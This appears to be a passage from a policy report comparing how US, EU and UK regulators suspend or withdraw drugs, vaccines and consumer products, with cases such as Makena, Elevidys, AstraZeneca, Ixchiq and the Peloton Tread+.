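Makena was a weekly hormone injection intended to prevent preterm birth in women who had already had one. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011. This kind of approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on evidence that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while the company runs a further trial to confirm it. In the first trial, of 463 women, 37.1% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on a placebo. The FDA took this as a sign that babies would probably be healthier, though the trial had not shown that they were.

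The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women and found almost no difference between Makena and placebo in the rate of birth before 35 weeks. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) gives the rates as 11.0% with Makena and 11.5% with placebo. The trial also found no significant improvement in the babies' health, but removing the drug from the market took years longer.

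| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The confirmatory trial ends |
| October 2019 | Researchers publish the results |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The maker requests a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the request |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| 19 January 2023 | The presiding officer reports |
| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval, effective the same day |

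The parties spent 24 of the 30 months between the proposal and the withdrawal waiting for a three-day hearing. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes a year of preparation that included disputes over documents, the wording of questions for the advisory committee, and the choice of extra members with the right expertise.

The maker, Covis, conceded that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. FDA staff found that differences between the women in the two trials could not explain the results. The committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit for babies, and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented preterm birth. The FDA Commissioner and the Chief Scientist, not the drug centre, made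 the final decision, and an earlier acting Commissioner had stepped aside because of her previous involvement. Covis therefore had a more independent decision-maker than the sponsor of a halted trial usually gets.

During the delay, patients kept receiving Makena and insurers kept paying for it. Between 2019 and 2021, at least 66,000 members of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, received Makena or a generic version. The Center for Evidence-based Policy estimates that Medicaid spent $354.8 million on Makena itself in those years. The health department's inspector general put the figure at nearly $700 million for 2018 to 2021, according to Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022). The lower estimate covers one year fewer and allows for the rebates that manufacturers owe Medicaid, which may explain much of the gap.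 Private insurers also kept covering the drug without restrictions after the trial failed. Citeline's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure* reports researchers' view that the drug's continued approval may have encouraged this.

Patients received weekly injections and risked side effects that included blood clots and depression, according to Fortune (2023). FDA argued in the questions and answers of its *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* that no risk is justified when a drug has not been shown to work. But the emergency power was poorly suited to Makena because the law requires an imminent hazard, and the drug's main fault was that it did not work.

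The withdrawal also covered eight generic versions, but it was not a recall, so doctors could still use stock that had already reached them (FDA, 2023). Pharmacies can still prepare medicines with the same ingredient for individual patients under certain conditions.

### A shorter procedure without a hearing

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena because the new law exempted cases already under way. For drugs with accelerated approval, it removed the sponsor's right to an informal hearing. The current text, on the official legal site GovInfo, requires the FDA to do the following before it withdraws approval:

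- give the sponsor notice and an explanation;
- offer a meeting with the Commissioner or someone the Commissioner chooses;
- allow a written appeal to the Commissioner, or to a designee who took no part in the proposal beyond that meeting and does not report to anyone below the Commissioner who did;
- invite public comments, and publish a summary of them with its response;
- consult an advisory committee if the sponsor asks and no committee has already advised on the matter.

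The law firm Keller and Heckman counts only two public hearings under the old procedure, for Makena and for the use of Avastin in breast cancer. The FDA first used the new procedure in 2024, to withdraw the cancer drug Pepaxto. Its maker, Oncopeptides, appealed in writing and met the Commissioner's designee, according to another law firm, Troutman Pepper (2024). An advisory committee had voted 14–2 against the drug in September 2022, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, so the final withdrawal still came more than a year later.

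AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* criticises the new law for setting few deadlines. The criticism is fair, since most of the Makena delay came before the hearing began, and nothing stops officials from taking as long over a meeting or an appeal. The more useful reform may be the FDA's new power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In draft guidance from December 2024, the FDA said it generally intends to use this power.

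Formal withdrawal is still rare. The HHS inspector general's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that firms or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the 278 accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2021, or about 36. According to Fortune, Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. In every earlier case, the maker withdrew the drug after the agency made its intention clear.

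### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. In July 2025 it had full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. By then two people had died after receiving it, apparently of acute liver failure. A third person had died in a trial of a related product from the same company, Sarepta Therapeutics.

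On 18 July FDA leaders met Sarepta and asked it to stop all shipments of Elevidys that day. Sarepta declined, and the FDA publicized the request in a press release, adding, "The company refused to do so." Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025) relayed Sarepta's position to families. The company said it had seen no new or changed safety signal in patients who could walk and would continue supplying them. It also pointed out that the latest death followed treatment with a different product, which had a different dose and manufacturing process.

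The FDA had other ways to put pressure on Sarepta. On the same day, it placed the company's trials for another form of muscular dystrophy on clinical hold. It also revoked a special designation for the technology behind Sarepta's treatments and told the company that only patients who could walk should receive Elevidys.

Three days later Sarepta gave in and announced a temporary pause in shipments. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said it was important to keep a "positive working relationship" with the FDA (Beaney, 2025, *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*). The company said the pause would also give it time to answer the agency's questions and finish revising the safety label. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) called the events "unsettling" for families.

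On 25 July the FDA announced that it was investigating the death on 7 June of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys. Within days the FDA and Brazilian health authorities concluded that the treatment had not caused his death. The FDA then recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, and by 30 July shipments had resumed, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). These were the patients Sarepta had wanted to supply on 18 July. Supplies for other patients remained on a voluntary hold with no announced end date.

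### Asking instead of ordering

Regulators may make requests like this, and use publicity, because formal suspension is slow or politically difficult. Requests and publicity are faster but carry fewer protections. The cases support the part about speed and protections. Sarepta announced its pause three days after the request, while Califano took 94 days to suspend phenformin and the FDA took 30 months to remove Makena. Califano's order ran to at least 58 pages, followed a public hearing and was reviewed by a judge, whereas Sarepta had only a meeting.

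The explanation of the FDA's motive is weaker. Gene therapies are covered by a different statute from ordinary drugs, with its own rules for suspending a licence, so the FDA was not simply avoiding the need to persuade the Secretary. A month after the Elevidys dispute, it formally suspended the licence of the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq. Asking first is also normal policy. Under the FDA's draft guidance, which PharmTech quotes, officials should discuss their concerns with a sponsor before proposing to withdraw an accelerated approval, and the sponsor may then withdraw the drug voluntarily. Officials may prefer a request because it is quick and usually works, even when a formal order would be practical.

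Requests have advantages. Early evidence of a suspected danger is often too thin to justify more than a short halt. For patients who could walk, the Elevidys pause lasted about a week and ended after investigators ruled out the drug as the cause of one death. Without a formal finding, both sides can change course more easily. A firm can also refuse, at least for a while. Covis refused to withdraw Makena and got its hearing, although patients and insurers bore the cost.

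But a firm that depends on the FDA for its other products is less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies. On the day Sarepta refused, it faced a halt to its trials and a public rebuke. If a firm complies, there may be no order for a court to review, and nobody has to show that the evidence met any standard. Patients also lose a chance to be heard, whereas those taking phenformin could speak at a hearing and then sue.

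Publicity makes this worse when it comes before the facts are known. The announcement about the boy's death told the public about a possible danger, but it also linked Elevidys to a death that the drug had not caused. Justice Jackson had raised a similar objection in the Nutrilite case. No court has found that the FDA meant to hurt Sarepta, and the agency had good reason to investigate a child's death. But since shipments had already stopped, it could have waited a few days for the answer before making the announcement.

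A request for a brief pause to answer a clear question is therefore easier to defend than one with no end date. When a maker agrees, at the FDA's request, to give up its approval and its right to a hearing, the eCFR requires the agency to publish a notice summarising both sides' views of the reasons. This safeguard applies to permanent removals and does not cover a temporary pause in shipments like Sarepta's.

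## Emergency reviews of medicines in the European Union

Any member state of the European Union can suspend a medicine on its own territory, whereas in the United States only one cabinet member can suspend an approved drug as an imminent hazard. Scientific committees then review the evidence for the whole Union, and their review leads to a binding decision. A member state can suspend a medicine within a day, but the review and decision can take months.

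### Suspension by a single country

The European Commission authorises some medicines for the whole EU, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and national authorities authorise the rest. The authorisation route determines what a national authority can suspend.

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) lets a member state suspend a national authorisation and prohibit the medicine's use when public health requires urgent action. A member state cannot suspend an authorisation that the Commission granted, but under Regulation 726/2004 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022) it can stop the medicine's use within its borders if urgent action is essential to protect human health or the environment. The Commission can also ask it to do so.

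Either way, the member state must give the Commission and the EMA its reasons by the next working day, and the other member states must be told too. The regulation also requires the member state to make sure health professionals quickly learn what it has done and why.

These emergency provisions set no deadline for telling the maker and do not require a hearing before a suspension, although the general EU principles of fairness still apply. They do not define "urgent" or specify how strong the evidence must be. The suspension has no expiry date and can last until the EU reaches a final decision. The main check on a hasty government is that it must justify its decision almost immediately to other regulators, who can examine the same evidence and decline to take the same action.

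### What starts a review

The urgent Union procedure, in Articles 107i to 107k of the directive, begins when safety monitoring leads a member state or the Commission to consider suspending or revoking an authorisation, banning supply or refusing a renewal. It also covers narrower restrictions, such as a lower dose, if the matter is urgent.

A maker cannot start the procedure itself, according to EMA's *Questions and answers*. But if it tells the authorities that it has stopped selling a medicine because of safety concerns, or intends to, they must start the procedure, and a committee then reviews the evidence. The Elevidys case exposed the lack of such a rule in the United States, where Sarepta's "voluntary" pause in shipments led to no formal procedure.

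The authority that starts the procedure must explain its concern and the action it is considering, and hand over all the relevant scientific information it has. The EMA then checks whether other products share the problem. It can extend the review to every medicine with the same active ingredient, or to a whole class of medicines. The makers of these medicines share the fee and cannot opt out of the review.

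The procedure differs in two cases. If only one member state has authorised the medicine, that state handles the problem alone. If the Commission authorised all the medicines concerned, Article 20 of the regulation applies. The same safety committee assesses the evidence, but the Commission sets the EMA's deadline according to urgency.

At any stage of the review, the Commission can also impose temporary measures on medicines that it authorised and ask member states to do the same for theirs. Under Article 20 it must first consult the EMA. According to an EMA overview, in exceptional cases a committee can adopt temporary measures at its first meeting on the case, while the scientific assessment continues. A temporary measure can bar the medicine for one group of patients rather than for everyone, and proportionality often requires this narrower restriction.

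### How the safety committee reaches its view

The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EMA's safety committee, assesses the evidence. Where possible, the EMA warns makers on the Wednesday before the committee first considers the case, but only for their information. The committee publishes its questions and sets a deadline for answers, which should be no more than 20 days away. Doctors, patients and members of the public can also submit evidence.

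After the evidence arrives, the members leading the assessment circulate a report by day 20. Their colleagues comment by day 35, the lead members revise the report by day 45, and the committee adopts its recommendation on day 60.

The directive gives the committee 60 days from "the information being submitted". The EMA timetable starts the count at the committee meeting after the deadline for evidence, normally the second meeting after the member state's notification, although the directive's wording seems to start it at the notification itself. The committee meets roughly every 30 days, so an ordinary review takes 90 to 120 days from notification to recommendation. The committee can agree to a shorter timetable in urgent cases and adopt a recommendation in writing between meetings.

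The difference matters to a maker whose medicine is already off the market in one country. That maker may wait longer than the 90 days the banker Mallen faced, and the wait is based on one government's judgement, whereas Mallen's followed a grand jury's finding.

The maker can respond during that time. It can submit written comments, and it receives the lead members' report before the committee votes. It can also ask to speak to the committee, which decides whether to allow this. The committee can also call the maker in itself. Under Article 20, the maker must have a chance to explain itself orally or in writing "whenever practicable".

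The EMA also gives every maker in the review the relevant data from all the others, generally without redactions, so that each can defend itself. Each firm therefore loses some secrecy but can see what its competitors have told the committee.

The maker has a more limited chance to respond than Covis had at its hearing over Makena, but it comes within months instead of after two years.

The committee can hold a public hearing if there is time and the extent and seriousness of the danger justify one. It must give due regard to the medicine's therapeutic effect, so both people who benefit from the medicine and those it may have injured have a reason to speak. Anyone with confidential data can ask to present it in a closed session, but only if the committee has already decided to hold a public hearing.

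The committee can recommend no action, more research, measures to reduce the risk, a change to the terms of the authorisation, suspension or permanent withdrawal. It must give reasons, and the recommendation includes any dissenting views and the grounds for them.

### Who makes the binding decision

The safety committee's recommendation does not bind anyone. What follows depends on who authorised the medicines.

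If the Commission authorised any of the medicines under review, the EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use has up to 30 days to give its opinion, and the Commission then decides. If all the authorisations are national, a coordination group of the member states has up to 30 days to take a position. If the group agrees unanimously, the member states must carry out the agreement on a fixed timetable. Otherwise, the majority's position goes to the Commission for a decision. If the Committee for Medicinal Products or the coordination group departs from the safety committee's recommendation, it must explain the scientific grounds.

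The country that first suspended the medicine therefore has to persuade others, unlike the FDA official who halts a drug trial. The European procedure can also be slow. The recommendation can take 120 days and the opinion another 30. Makers then have up to 22 days to finish translating documents into the EU's languages. The Commission begins its own process only after that, so more than five months can pass before it starts. Article 20 requires it to decide "without undue delay" but sets no deadline.

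A maker can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, as GE Healthcare did over its contrast agents and Acino over clopidogrel. It has to challenge a purely national suspension in that country's courts. Because courts can give public health heavy weight when deciding whether to lift a suspension while the case is pending, most makers probably have their best chance to change the outcome during the safety committee's review.

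### What the EMA publishes

| Stage | What the public can read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the review | The reason for it, the member state's notification and scientific background, the medicines concerned, the committee's questions, the timetable and a form for sending evidence | The working day after the safety committee first meets on the case, or sooner if urgent |
| Safety committee's recommendation | A summary | The working day after the meeting |
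| Opinion or position of the second body | A plain account, with advice for patients and health professionals | The Friday of the meeting week |
| Binding outcome | The safety committee's full assessment report, in English | About a week after the decision |
| Binding outcome, in every EU language | The second body's opinion or position and its annexes | Within four weeks of a Commission decision, or eight weeks of a unanimous position |

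The public may hear of an American clinical hold only from the company. In an urgent Union procedure, the accusation and the accusing government's evidence are public from the start. This helps outsiders judge the case, but it also exposes the maker to the damage that Justice Jackson feared from publicity before trial.

The process is weakest before the committee votes, when makers can read the lead members' assessment but patients and doctors generally cannot. They see the full reasoning only after the decision, too late to correct a mistake in it.

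### What the new medicines law changes

In November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a broad reform of EU medicines law, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). Much of the reform concerns shortages and the sale of cheaper generics.

The compromise texts of February 2026 left the emergency powers almost unchanged. The draft directive from the Council of the EU kept the urgent Union procedure's triggers, 60-day limit and duty to notify by the next working day. At a public hearing, the safety committee would have to consider a medicine's "clinical context" as well as its therapeutic effect. When the committee recommended conditions to reduce a risk, it would have to say when they should take effect.

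The companion text, the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), would require the Commission to use implementing acts, which are formal legal decisions, for its temporary measures under the replacement for Article 20. Neither draft gives makers a right to speak to the safety committee or sets an expiry date for national suspensions.

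EMA expects the new EU pharmaceutical laws to enter into force in 2026, followed by a transition period until 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

### The Covid-19 vaccine pauses of 2021

Member states can respond very differently to the same evidence, as they did with the AstraZeneca vaccine. In March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch after reports of blood clots in people who had received it. Denmark then stopped using the vaccine altogether, and within days Germany, France, Italy and Spain did too.

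The EMA's safety committee reported later that month, far sooner than the ordinary timetable would have required. It concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots. But the committee could not rule out a link to a very rare combination of clots and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. In April the EMA added this combination to the vaccine's listed side effects.

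Most countries resumed vaccination after the first finding. France resumed only for older adults, while Germany resumed for all adults and later added an age limit. Denmark instead dropped the vaccine from its national programme. These choices were consistent with the EMA's judgement, which concerned whether the vaccine should stay on the market. Each government still had to decide whom to offer it to, given how fast the virus was spreading and which other vaccines it had.

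An example with invented numbers shows why age mattered. Suppose a pause delays the vaccination of 700,000 people by one week. Without the vaccine, 1 in 200 of them would catch the virus that week, and the vaccine would prevent 70% of those infections. The pause causes 2,450 extra infections. That means about 25 extra deaths if the people are old and 1 in 100 of those infected die, but only about 0.25 if they are young and 1 in 10,000 die.

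If the vaccine causes a fatal clot in 1 person in 500,000, vaccinating all 700,000 would cause 1.4 deaths on average. The pause prevents those deaths only if the inquiry leads people to take a safer vaccine, rather than the same one a week later. Among older people, the pause causes many more deaths than it could prevent, but it may be worthwhile for younger people. If regulators already suspected that age mattered, pausing vaccination only for younger people would have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm.

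Any real estimate of the harm caused by the pause depends on the same quantities, and on two that the example leaves out. Infected people can infect others, which increases the harm, and countries can later catch up on missed doses, which reduces it. The effect on public trust is even harder to isolate. If confidence in a vaccine falls during a pause, either the pause or the reports of clots that led to it may have frightened people. Comparing opinion before and after cannot separate the two. Comparing countries that paused with countries that did not would help, though they may have differed in other ways.

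The United States faced the same problem in April 2021, when a few people developed similar clots after receiving Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause. Later that month, after an outside advisory committee discussed the evidence in public, they lifted the pause and added a warning about the clots. Like the request to Sarepta, the recommendation was not an order. But it covered the whole country and vaccination sites largely followed it, so Americans did not face differing suspensions and age limits as Europeans did.

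### Two regulators and one vaccine

The Ixchiq vaccine protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease that can cause severe joint pain. It contains a live but weakened form of the virus. In 2025, European and US regulators received reports of serious illness after vaccination, many of them in older people.

The EU temporarily barred a chikungunya vaccine for older people while the EMA's safety committee reviewed the evidence. The committee then recommended lifting the restriction. Older people were more likely to suffer serious side effects, but also more likely to become severely ill with chikungunya. The committee advised giving the vaccine to people of any age only if they were at significant risk of infection, and only after weighing the benefits and risks for each person.

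The FDA also began with older people, recommending that they pause use of the vaccine, and later lifted the pause but strengthened the warnings. In August 2025, it suspended the licence for everyone with immediate effect. It cited further reports of serious illness resembling chikungunya and concluded that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. Ixchiq had accelerated approval based on antibody levels, so its maker, Valneva, still had to confirm that the vaccine protected people in practice.

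The regulators may have disagreed more about the vaccine's benefit than about its danger. The French island of La Réunion, part of the EU, had a large chikungunya outbreak in 2025, and a vaccine with serious side effects can still be worthwhile for people who are likely to catch the disease. Most American users were travellers, whose risk of infection is usually much lower and who can often protect themselves by avoiding mosquito bites. That difference could justify a stricter rule in the United States, but it is a weaker argument for suspending the licence altogether. Some travellers and laboratory workers also face a high risk, and restricting the vaccine to them would have kept it available to those who needed it most.

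## Suspension notices and public warnings for consumer products

Most consumer products go on sale without official approval. Regulators therefore tend to learn of a dangerous toy or heater after people already own it, and must decide quickly whether to stop sales and what to tell the public. British authorities can stop sales with a suspension notice, and firms can claim compensation if the suspicion was wrong. EU authorities have wide powers to restrict a product and share warnings through a common alert system. The American regulator can rarely force a halt quickly, so it relies on voluntary recalls and public warnings, but federal law restricts those warnings too.

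### The British suspension notice

Section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* lets an authority serve a suspension notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that goods breach a safety rule. The recipient may not supply the goods or offer them for sale without the authority's consent, and ignoring the notice is an offence. Regulation 11 of *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* gives authorities a similar power over consumer products in general, which fills gaps between the more specific rules.

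| | Section 14 | Regulation 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest halt | Six months | The time needed to organise safety checks, which the notice must state |
| Hearing before the notice | Not required by the section | Whenever feasible; otherwise afterwards |
| Time to go to court | While the notice is in force | 21 days |
| When a court may cancel the notice | There was no breach (different in Scotland) | There was no breach, or the notice was disproportionate |

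Both kinds of notice must identify the product, give reasons and explain how to challenge the notice. A local council can serve either kind without asking a minister or a judge.

The 2005 regulations require stronger evidence for stronger measures. An authority can order a suspension if it suspects a breach, but to order a withdrawal it needs reasonable grounds for believing that the product is dangerous. Before ordering a recall, it must also conclude that nothing milder would work and that the firm's own efforts fall short. It must give the firm ten days' notice, during which the firm can demand an independent expert opinion at its own expense. If the risk is serious and urgent, the authority can skip the notice and the expert opinion, and need not wait to see whether the firm's own efforts succeed.

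The time limits on a suspension keep it tied to the inquiry. An authority cannot serve a second section 14 notice on the same firm for the same goods unless a prosecution or forfeiture case is pending when the first notice ends. It therefore has six months to bring a case or let the suspension end. Regulation 11 sets no maximum, but a court can shorten the suspension to the time needed for the safety checks. These limits address the problem in the earlier worked example, where a halt that outlasted its inquiry became far more costly.

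An authority needs only to suspect a breach to stop sales with a section 14 notice, but it is harder for a firm to get the notice cancelled early. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, magistrates can cancel it only if they are satisfied that there was no breach, so the firm has to disprove the breach. In Scotland, a sheriff can cancel the notice if the authorities have not started a prosecution or forfeiture case, or if that case is over. A firm there can therefore get a notice cancelled because the authorities have been slow, without proving that its goods were lawful.

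The 2005 regulations let a court suspend a recall notice while the firm appeals, but they do not provide for this with a suspension notice. A firm may therefore be unable to sell its product for most of the suspension period before it gets a ruling.

### Paying for a mistaken suspicion

If the goods comply with the rules, the authority that served the notice must compensate anyone with an interest in them for loss the notice caused, unless that person's own neglect or default led to it. Under section 14, an arbitrator settles disputes about the amount. American drug sponsors have no comparable right when a clinical hold proves unnecessary.

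Compensation after a suspension depends on whether the product broke a rule, not on whether it was dangerous. The 2005 regulations require a producer to mark its name and address on the product or packaging unless this is unreasonable. A harmless toy without an address could be in breach, and its maker might get no compensation. After a withdrawal or recall, compensation depends on whether the product was dangerous, so a firm is less likely to lose it over an administrative breach.

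Compensation also changes the authority's incentives. Suppose a council thinks there is a 60% chance that a heater breaks the rules, and six weeks of tests would cost the seller £20,000 a week. If the heater complies, the council owes £120,000, so the expected cost of serving the notice is 40% of that, or £48,000. This should discourage careless notices. But because the council pays from its own budget and most of the people it protects live elsewhere, it may hold back even when a suspension would be well worth its cost to the country. A national compensation fund would protect firms equally well and remove that bias, though councils would then have less reason to be careful.

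The national regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), publishes its enforcement actions and names the businesses concerned. Its list for October 2025 to March 2026 includes a suspension notice for a product marketed as "Kids Stuff" and a withdrawal notice for a musical toy that could release small parts and choke a child (OPSS, 2026). Compensation should cover lost sales that a firm can trace to a mistaken notice, but lost reputation is harder to value.

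A notice also binds only the person who receives it, so when one seller stops, another can list the same product. In October 2026 the consumer organisation Which? searched online marketplaces for products with well-known safety problems and found 40 within a few hours. Walsh reports in *It's time to finally stop unsafe products being sold online* that they included "energy-saving" plugs already covered by official safety alerts.

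### What Britain plans to change

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers rewrite much of this system, but it had not changed section 14 by August 2026. Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) describes it as an enabling law, with ministers supplying the detailed rules later. *A new dawn* (Popat, Dilworth and Maxwell, 2025) calls its enforcement powers "sweeping" because ministers can use them to create new criminal offences. The Act's first uses were modest. Parallel Parliament's *Products* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that the government had updated rules on outdoor noise and would update those on machinery next.

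The UK government published its larger plans later that month in *The UK's new core product regulation market surveillance and enforcement framework* (2026). It proposed a single set of enforcement powers to replace those now spread over more than 71 pieces of legislation. Authorities would be able to suspend supply during an investigation and impose civil fines, which are quicker than prosecutions.

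The government is also considering letting the Secretary of State temporarily restrict a product when nobody yet knows whether it is harmful but there is reason to believe it might pose a serious risk, such as long-term harm from a chemical. The restriction could last for a fixed period or until the producer supplied enough evidence of safety. The FDA can similarly halt a drug trial because the sponsor has not provided enough information. An open-ended restriction is riskier for firms, because evidence about long-term harm can take years to collect and the restriction could become a ban in practice. The regular reviews that the government proposes would be the main protection against that.

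Authorities could also accept a firm's promise to fix a problem instead of stopping its sales. OPSS already does this for electric vehicle chargers. In November 2023 a manufacturer told OPSS that its chargers did not fully meet a security requirement, and promised to fix this by June 2024. OPSS concluded that consumers were not at risk and let sales continue while the firm wrote a software update. The firm then installed the update on the chargers it had sold in the meantime. The approach worked because the defect was minor and the firm could repair products after selling them.

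Cooley's *UK product safety overhaul* (2026) reports that the government planned to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation closing on 23 June, but Which? was still waiting for the new rules in late October. The proposals leave out stand-alone software, and the 2025 Act covers AI only as a component of a physical product, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on proposals to reform the UK's general product safety* (2026). The new powers could therefore stop sales of a talking toy but not access to a frontier model over the internet.

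### Restricting a product in the EU

In the EU, each country's market surveillance authorities check products on sale. Their main powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, which has applied since 16 July 2021 and covers non-food products, according to the consultation text in Symop's *Public Consultation on the revision of the Market Surveillance Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2026). The EU AI Act extends these powers to AI systems.

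An authority can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, buy samples under a false identity and take products apart. If it finds that a product is unsafe or breaks the rules, it first tells the firm to correct the problem by a set date. If the firm does not, the authority can restrict or ban sales, or order a withdrawal or recall. The authority can also have an online listing taken down when a serious risk cannot be removed in any other way.

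Article 18 of the regulation requires the authority to tell the firm the exact grounds for a measure and how to appeal. Before it acts, the authority must give the firm at least ten working days to respond, unless the measure is too urgent to wait. After an urgent measure, it must hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The regulation sets no deadline in days for this review, a gap similar to the one the US Supreme Court objected to in the Barchi case. The EU authority also reviews its own decision, so a firm that wants an independent review has to go to a national court. The regulation sets no maximum length for a national restriction and leaves any compensation to other laws.

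Imported goods have a much firmer deadline. If customs officers suspect a problem, they suspend the release of the goods and tell the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not ask them within four working days to continue the suspension, they must release the goods, provided the other import requirements are met. The default favours the importer, as it favours the sponsor of a new American drug trial. A short deadline suits goods in a warehouse, because the authority can inspect them immediately and the importer pays for storage during the suspension.

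A restriction in one country can also lead to action in others. Under many EU product laws, the authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states why it acted. If none objects within a set period, typically three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take similar steps. If one objects, the Commission decides. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) is guidance meant to help authorities in different countries follow the same procedures.

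The European Commission plans to revise these rules and expected to propose a new market surveillance law in the third quarter of 2026, as part of a wider European Product Act (European Commission, 2026). According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the main concerns are outdated legislation and unsafe products that people order online from outside the EU.

### Safety Gate

National authorities use a system called Safety Gate to warn each other about dangerous non-food products. The public can read most alerts on its website, which normally shows the product, its brand, the danger and the action taken. An authority in another country can then look for the same product in its own market.

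Authorities posted 2,117 alerts in 2022, 3,412 in 2023 and 4,137 in 2024. They may have tested more products over this period, and a new chemical restriction can make many existing products unlawful at once, so the near doubling of alerts does not mean that products became twice as dangerous. Cosmetics accounted for over a third of the 2024 alerts, largely because many contained a fragrance ingredient that the EU had banned in 2022.

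Marketplaces have become easier for the authorities to reach. In a 2026 check of 35 marketplaces, 91% had registered with the Safety Gate portal and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). But 42% of the nearly 1,700 listings checked lacked required information, such as who in the EU was responsible for the product. If an authority cannot identify the responsible firm, it cannot give the firm a hearing or order it to act.

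### Recalls and court orders in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most American consumer products. Manufacturers, importers and sellers must report to it immediately if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A firm that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

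Nearly all recalls that follow are voluntary. The firm and the CPSC agree on a remedy, such as a repair or refund, and on the wording of a joint announcement. Under a "fast track" programme, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous if the firm starts a recall within 20 working days. The firm avoids an official finding that injured customers could use against it, and the public gets a quicker recall.

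If the firm refuses, the CPSC has to bring an administrative case, with a trial-like hearing, before it can order a recall. In July 2021 it brought such a case against Amazon over products including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. It issued its final order in January 2025, three and a half years later, which was about a year longer than the Makena withdrawal took.

The CPSC has two ways to act sooner, and both require a judge. While an administrative case is under way, it can ask a federal court to stop distribution of the product. It can also sue over an "imminently hazardous" product, one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The court can then order a warning, a recall or the seizure of the goods. Such suits are rare, but the government brought one against makers of all-terrain vehicles in 1987 and settled the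 following year. Unlike a British firm, an American firm gets an independent decision before it loses any sales. However, American officials must prepare a court case when they may have little more than suspicion.

### Section 6(b)

A public warning is the quickest tool left to the CPSC, and section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act controls how it uses it. If a planned disclosure would let the public readily identify a product's manufacturer, the CPSC must normally do the following:

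1. send the manufacturer a summary of the information at least 15 days in advance and invite comments;
2. take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair;
3. if the manufacturer says the information is inaccurate and the CPSC still intends to publish, give at least five days' further notice, during which the manufacturer can ask a court to block publication.

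The CPSC can shorten both periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. Neither period applies if the agency has sued over an imminent hazard or has reasonable cause to believe the product violates a safety rule.

Information that a firm reports gets stronger protection. The CPSC generally cannot publish it unless the firm agrees, the two have settled on a remedy, the CPSC has started a formal case, or it makes the public health finding. If the CPSC publishes something inaccurate or misleading, it must publish a retraction as prominently as the original.

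### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton's Tread+ was a treadmill that cost about $4,300. It had a belt of thick rubber slats and stood high enough off the floor to pull a child, a pet or a ball under its back end. Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 but did not tell the CPSC until after a six-year-old had died in 2021. By then it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine, 13 of them involving injuries.

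The CPSC wanted a recall, but Peloton resisted. On 17 April 2021, the agency told people with small children or pets to stop using the machine immediately. It cited 39 incidents, including the death, and released a video of a child being dragged under the belt. At least one incident apparently happened while a parent was running, so locking the machine between workouts would not be enough.

Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". It said owners could continue using the Tread+ if they followed the safety instructions, which included keeping children and pets away. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much a maker can expect of its customers. The CPSC's position was stronger, since a parent on a treadmill cannot easily watch the floor behind it.

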